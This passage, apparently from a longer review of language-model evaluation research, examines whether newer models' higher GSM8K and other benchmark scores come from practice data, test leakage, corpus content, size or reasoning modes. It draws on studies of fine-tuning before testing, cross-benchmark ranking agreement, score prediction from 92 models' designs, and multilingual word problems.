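This division assumes that practice during pretraining has the same effect as fine-tuning afterwards. To check this, the researchers trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones by their compute and GSM8K score. It was right 73.9% of the time. After the older models were trained on 64,000 practice examples, it was right only 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. This shows that practice can make an older model score like a newer one, but not that the newer models' developers added practice.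 A corpus with more mathematics pages might have raised the scores just as much.

Leaked test questions are another possible cause of the original gap. On ARC and HellaSwag, two multiple-choice benchmarks, the newer models had almost no lead when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave the possible answers. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. The questions were the same, so the newer models were probably better at answering in that format and hadn't just memorized the answers. There is no equivalent experiment for GSM8K, but the drops on GSM1k were too small for leaks to explain most of a 19-point gap.

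The study can't separate the effect of worked steps from that of mathematical content either. Every fine-tuning example contained both a problem and a worked solution, so the older models got CoT training and practice with GSM8K-style problems at the same time. Fine-tuning another copy of each model on the same problems with only the answers would help to separate the two effects. Cobbe and colleagues' much smaller experiment suggests that the steps would account for a good part of the gain, though their model also had a calculator when it wrote steps.

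### Harder tests and later models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparison in several ways. The table gives the size of each gap at equal compute, in points:

| Comparison | Before equal practice | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, before and after November 2023 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Base models, before and after September 2023 | 15.8 | 0.5 |
| Base models, before and after January 2024 | 14.6 | 0.9 |
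| Older base models, with and without practice | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| 36 chat and instruction-tuned models | 15.4 | 2.7 |
| Base models on the hardest MATH problems | 1.6 | 1.3 |

All the rows except the last are for GSM8K. The exact date doesn't matter much, and the result also holds fairly well for chat models, which had already received some instruction tuning.

The exception was the hardest MATH problems, on which the newer models' lead shrank by only about a fifth and was still statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning examples weren't similar enough to these problems, which contain far more typeset equations. That is plausible, but the newer models may also have learned some mathematics that practice on easy word problems can't teach. The test has little power to distinguish these explanations, because the best and worst models were only about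 16 points apart.

On contest mathematics, fine-tuning two models on the same data can widen the gap between them, as it did for Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 with LIMO's 817 examples. The finding that such fine-tuning makes models perform equally well may therefore apply only to fairly easy problems.

The newest models in the study date from June 2024. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, included somewhat later ones, such as Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. They fine-tuned 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks in turn. Then they asked whether different benchmarks rank the models in the same order, using a measure called Kendall's tau:

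τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Before fine-tuning, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, which means that, if there are no ties, two benchmarks rank 76% of model pairs in the same order. After fine-tuning, the average was 0.76, or 88% of pairs. For the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement between these two therefore seems to have come from models' earlier training being more relevant to one test than the other.

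Zhang and colleagues also compared the GSM8K ranking with rankings by how well the models predict new text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and scientific abstracts. The rank correlation (τ) was only about 0.3 before fine-tuning, but rose to between 0.66 and 0.74 after they fine-tuned the models on each test and each kind of text. This fits the idea that pretraining loss determines how good a model can become at word problems, and that the model needs practice before its score fully reflects that ability.

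A single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in all the fine-tuned scores, up from 70% before fine-tuning, and it rose with pretraining compute. But the benchmarks' rankings agreed much less among models of similar size. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, average τ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still ranked more than a third of the pairs in opposite orders, on average. Some of this disagreement must be noise, because models with similar compute also have similar scores. These results mean compute is a good explanation for why a 14-billion-parameter model beats a 1-billion-parameter one, but a poor explanation for differences between models of about the same size.

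Zhang and colleagues didn't estimate how far newer models lead at equal compute, so this isn't a direct repeat of the earlier test. Neither study includes models released after 2024 or models trained to write long chains of thought. Fine-tuning a model like GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 this way would require its developer's cooperation.

### Predicting scores from 92 models' designs

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict the benchmark scores of 92 base models from their design and training data, without fine-tuning any of them. The models were released between 2019 and 2024. If only model size and the amount of training text mattered, other information wouldn't improve the predictions.

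They divided the models into three groups and predicted the scores in each group after fitting their method to the other two. On GSM8K, always guessing the median score gave an average error of 15.65 points. A simple formula based on the numbers of parameters and training tokens reduced the error to 11.03. With the same two numbers, a more flexible method based on decision trees had an error of 6.04, and adding other features reduced it to 5.10.

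Model size and amount of training text predict GSM8K scores fairly well, and the additional features remove about a sixth of the remaining error. Liu and colleagues found that this improvement was highly statistically significant, but they tested it by repeating the procedure with 50 random seeds on the same 92 models. The result therefore shows that the improvement doesn't depend on the choice of seed, but leaves open whether it would appear with a different set of models.

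Good predictions from token counts don't prove that more tokens raise scores, because the token count also partly identifies who made a model and when. For example, 17 of the 92 models are versions of Pythia, which trained on about 300 billion tokens and scores poorly on GSM8K. If some of them are in the groups used for fitting, the decision trees can learn to predict near-zero scores for models with 300 billion tokens, even if the cause is that the Pile contains few word problems. Liu and colleagues apparently didn't keep model families together when they divided the models.

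The most useful features for predicting GSM8K scores were the shares of reference works and books in the corpus and the variation in how educational the model's own writing was. Liu and colleagues collected this writing by having each model produce 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt, as a clue to its training data. One of Qwen2-72B's texts was a multiple-choice exercise about what different families would pay for cinema tickets.

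Liu and colleagues classify worked exercises as reference material, along with textbooks and encyclopedias, so the reference share of a corpus may partly represent worked exercises. They couldn't test this directly because their records divide each corpus into web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text, with no category for mathematics. They also excluded models that were trained further after pretraining, so the study contains no information about fine-tuning on worked solutions.

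The share of code was not among the features selected for GSM8K, although it was selected for several other benchmarks. Code may still affect performance on word problems, since a feature can be left out when others carry similar information. Liu and colleagues trained small models to check two of their other findings, one about code and language tasks and the other about web text and truthfulness, but they did not test their GSM8K findings this way.

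### Size, thinking and language

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) extends GSM-Symbolic's 100 templates to 15 languages, with 20 versions of each in every language, or 30,000 word problems in all. Native speakers translated the templates and adapted the names, currencies and units. The outcome is whether a model solves a particular problem. The models all have public parameters and include recent ones such as Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3.

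If *p* is the probability that a model solves a given problem, their regression has roughly this form:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₁ × size + β₂ × reasoning + β₃ × resources + … + *u*

"Reasoning" records whether the model generates long reasoning, and "resources" is based on the number of web pages in the language. The term *u* combines separate adjustments for the model family, model, language, template and other factors. The family adjustment absorbs the effects of whatever related models share, such as their corpus, tokenizer and later training.

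The coefficients for an increase of one standard deviation were 1.77 for size (1.88 in another part of the paper), 0.77 for language resources and 0.67 for reasoning. If a model solves a problem half the time, an increase of one standard deviation in size would raise that to about 85%, and the same increase in reasoning would raise it to about 66%.

These numbers don't show that size matters almost three times as much as chain-of-thought training. The size coefficient is for one standard deviation of size, which depends on which models the researchers chose. If their sizes had been more similar, the coefficient would have been smaller. The prompt also asked every model to solve the problem step by step, so the reasoning coefficient measures the benefit of a reasoning mode over ordinary written steps, mostly within the same model, rather than the benefit of steps over no steps. That benefit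 was smaller in larger models.

The regression can't explain why one family is better than another, because it adjusts for family and so removes the differences that the common explanation is meant to account for. It is more informative about the amount of text. When the same model is tested on the same templates in two languages, its size and design stay constant, and it does better in the language with more web pages. Enevoldsen and colleagues estimate that a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

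This supports the premise that more text improves scores on word problems, but the improvement may be mainly in understanding the language. Languages with many web pages probably also have more worked exercises and instruction data. The gap between languages was smaller in larger models and when reasoning was turned on.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning, CoT and base models, but it is less relevant than that comparison might suggest because it doesn't test arithmetic or word problems. In each of 2 to 15 rounds, a model presses one of four buttons and sees red or green. One button gives red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the model has to say which one is different.

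Multiplying odds gives the best final choice. Each red from a button multiplies the odds that the button is the special one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Two reds and a green give 1.8 × 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.65, so that button is a worse guess than one the model has never pressed. This calculation takes some number sense, but a model could also do fairly well by roughly counting reds and greens.

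Guiomar and colleagues tested eight models with low and high reasoning effort. More reasoning reduced the loss from poor final choices by 10.9 points on average, but reduced the loss from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0 points. Since this compares each model with itself, it shows the effect of longer reasoning, not of training. The differences between the three groups can't isolate the effect of training either, because the base models could write only one token while the CoT models could write up to 500.

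### Why these comparisons can't settle the causes

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also split their 56 models by language. At equal compute, models trained on both English and Chinese scored 12.5 points higher on GSM8K than those trained mainly on English. The gap fell to 1.1 points after all the models received the same extra training on math problems, which suggests that Chinese text explains little of the original difference. The bilingual models had presumably already seen more word problems, and many of them were also newer.

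When two possible causes always occur together, no regression can separate them. Suppose a model's score is

*S* = *a* + *bX* + *cY*

where *X* is 1 if the model practiced on worked problems and *Y* is 1 if its developer filtered the web text well. If every developer who did one also did the other, *X* always equals *Y*, and the data reveal only the sum *b* + *c*. An effect of 15 points from practice and 5 from filtering would look exactly like one of 5 and 15. Adding more models of the same kind doesn't help. The 56-model study is stronger than an ordinary regression because the researchers changed *X* themselves, but they left *Y* and everything else about pretraining as they found it.

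Many of the models are also close relatives. Of the 20 in the study that clearly date from after November 2023, eight are Qwen models. If models in a family share a corpus, they also share its advantages, and eight of them don't provide eight independent pieces of evidence. A common approximation for the effective number is

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of models in the family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With eight models and a correlation of 0.8, it is about 1.2. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues allowed for this by calculating their standard errors by family, but with only about 20 families, such standard errors tend to be too small.

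Undisclosed data also limit which models researchers can compare. The 56-model study and Liu and colleagues' analysis of 92 models both included only models with a published token count. That requirement excludes GPT-3.5 and nearly all the leading commercial models since. It also excludes Mistral 7B, so neither study can show what caused that model's lead over Llama 2 7B. Developers who publish their token counts may also train their models differently from those who don't.

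A regression that fits well across many models may still explain little of the difference between two of them. After equal practice, the regression for the 56 base models left about 4% of the variation in GSM8K scores unexplained. If the scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible when they range from near zero to about 80%, the typical error would be √0.042 × 25, or about 5 points. That is close to the average error in Liu and colleagues' best predictions. So if one model leads another by 5 points, the cause could easily be something that neither study measured.
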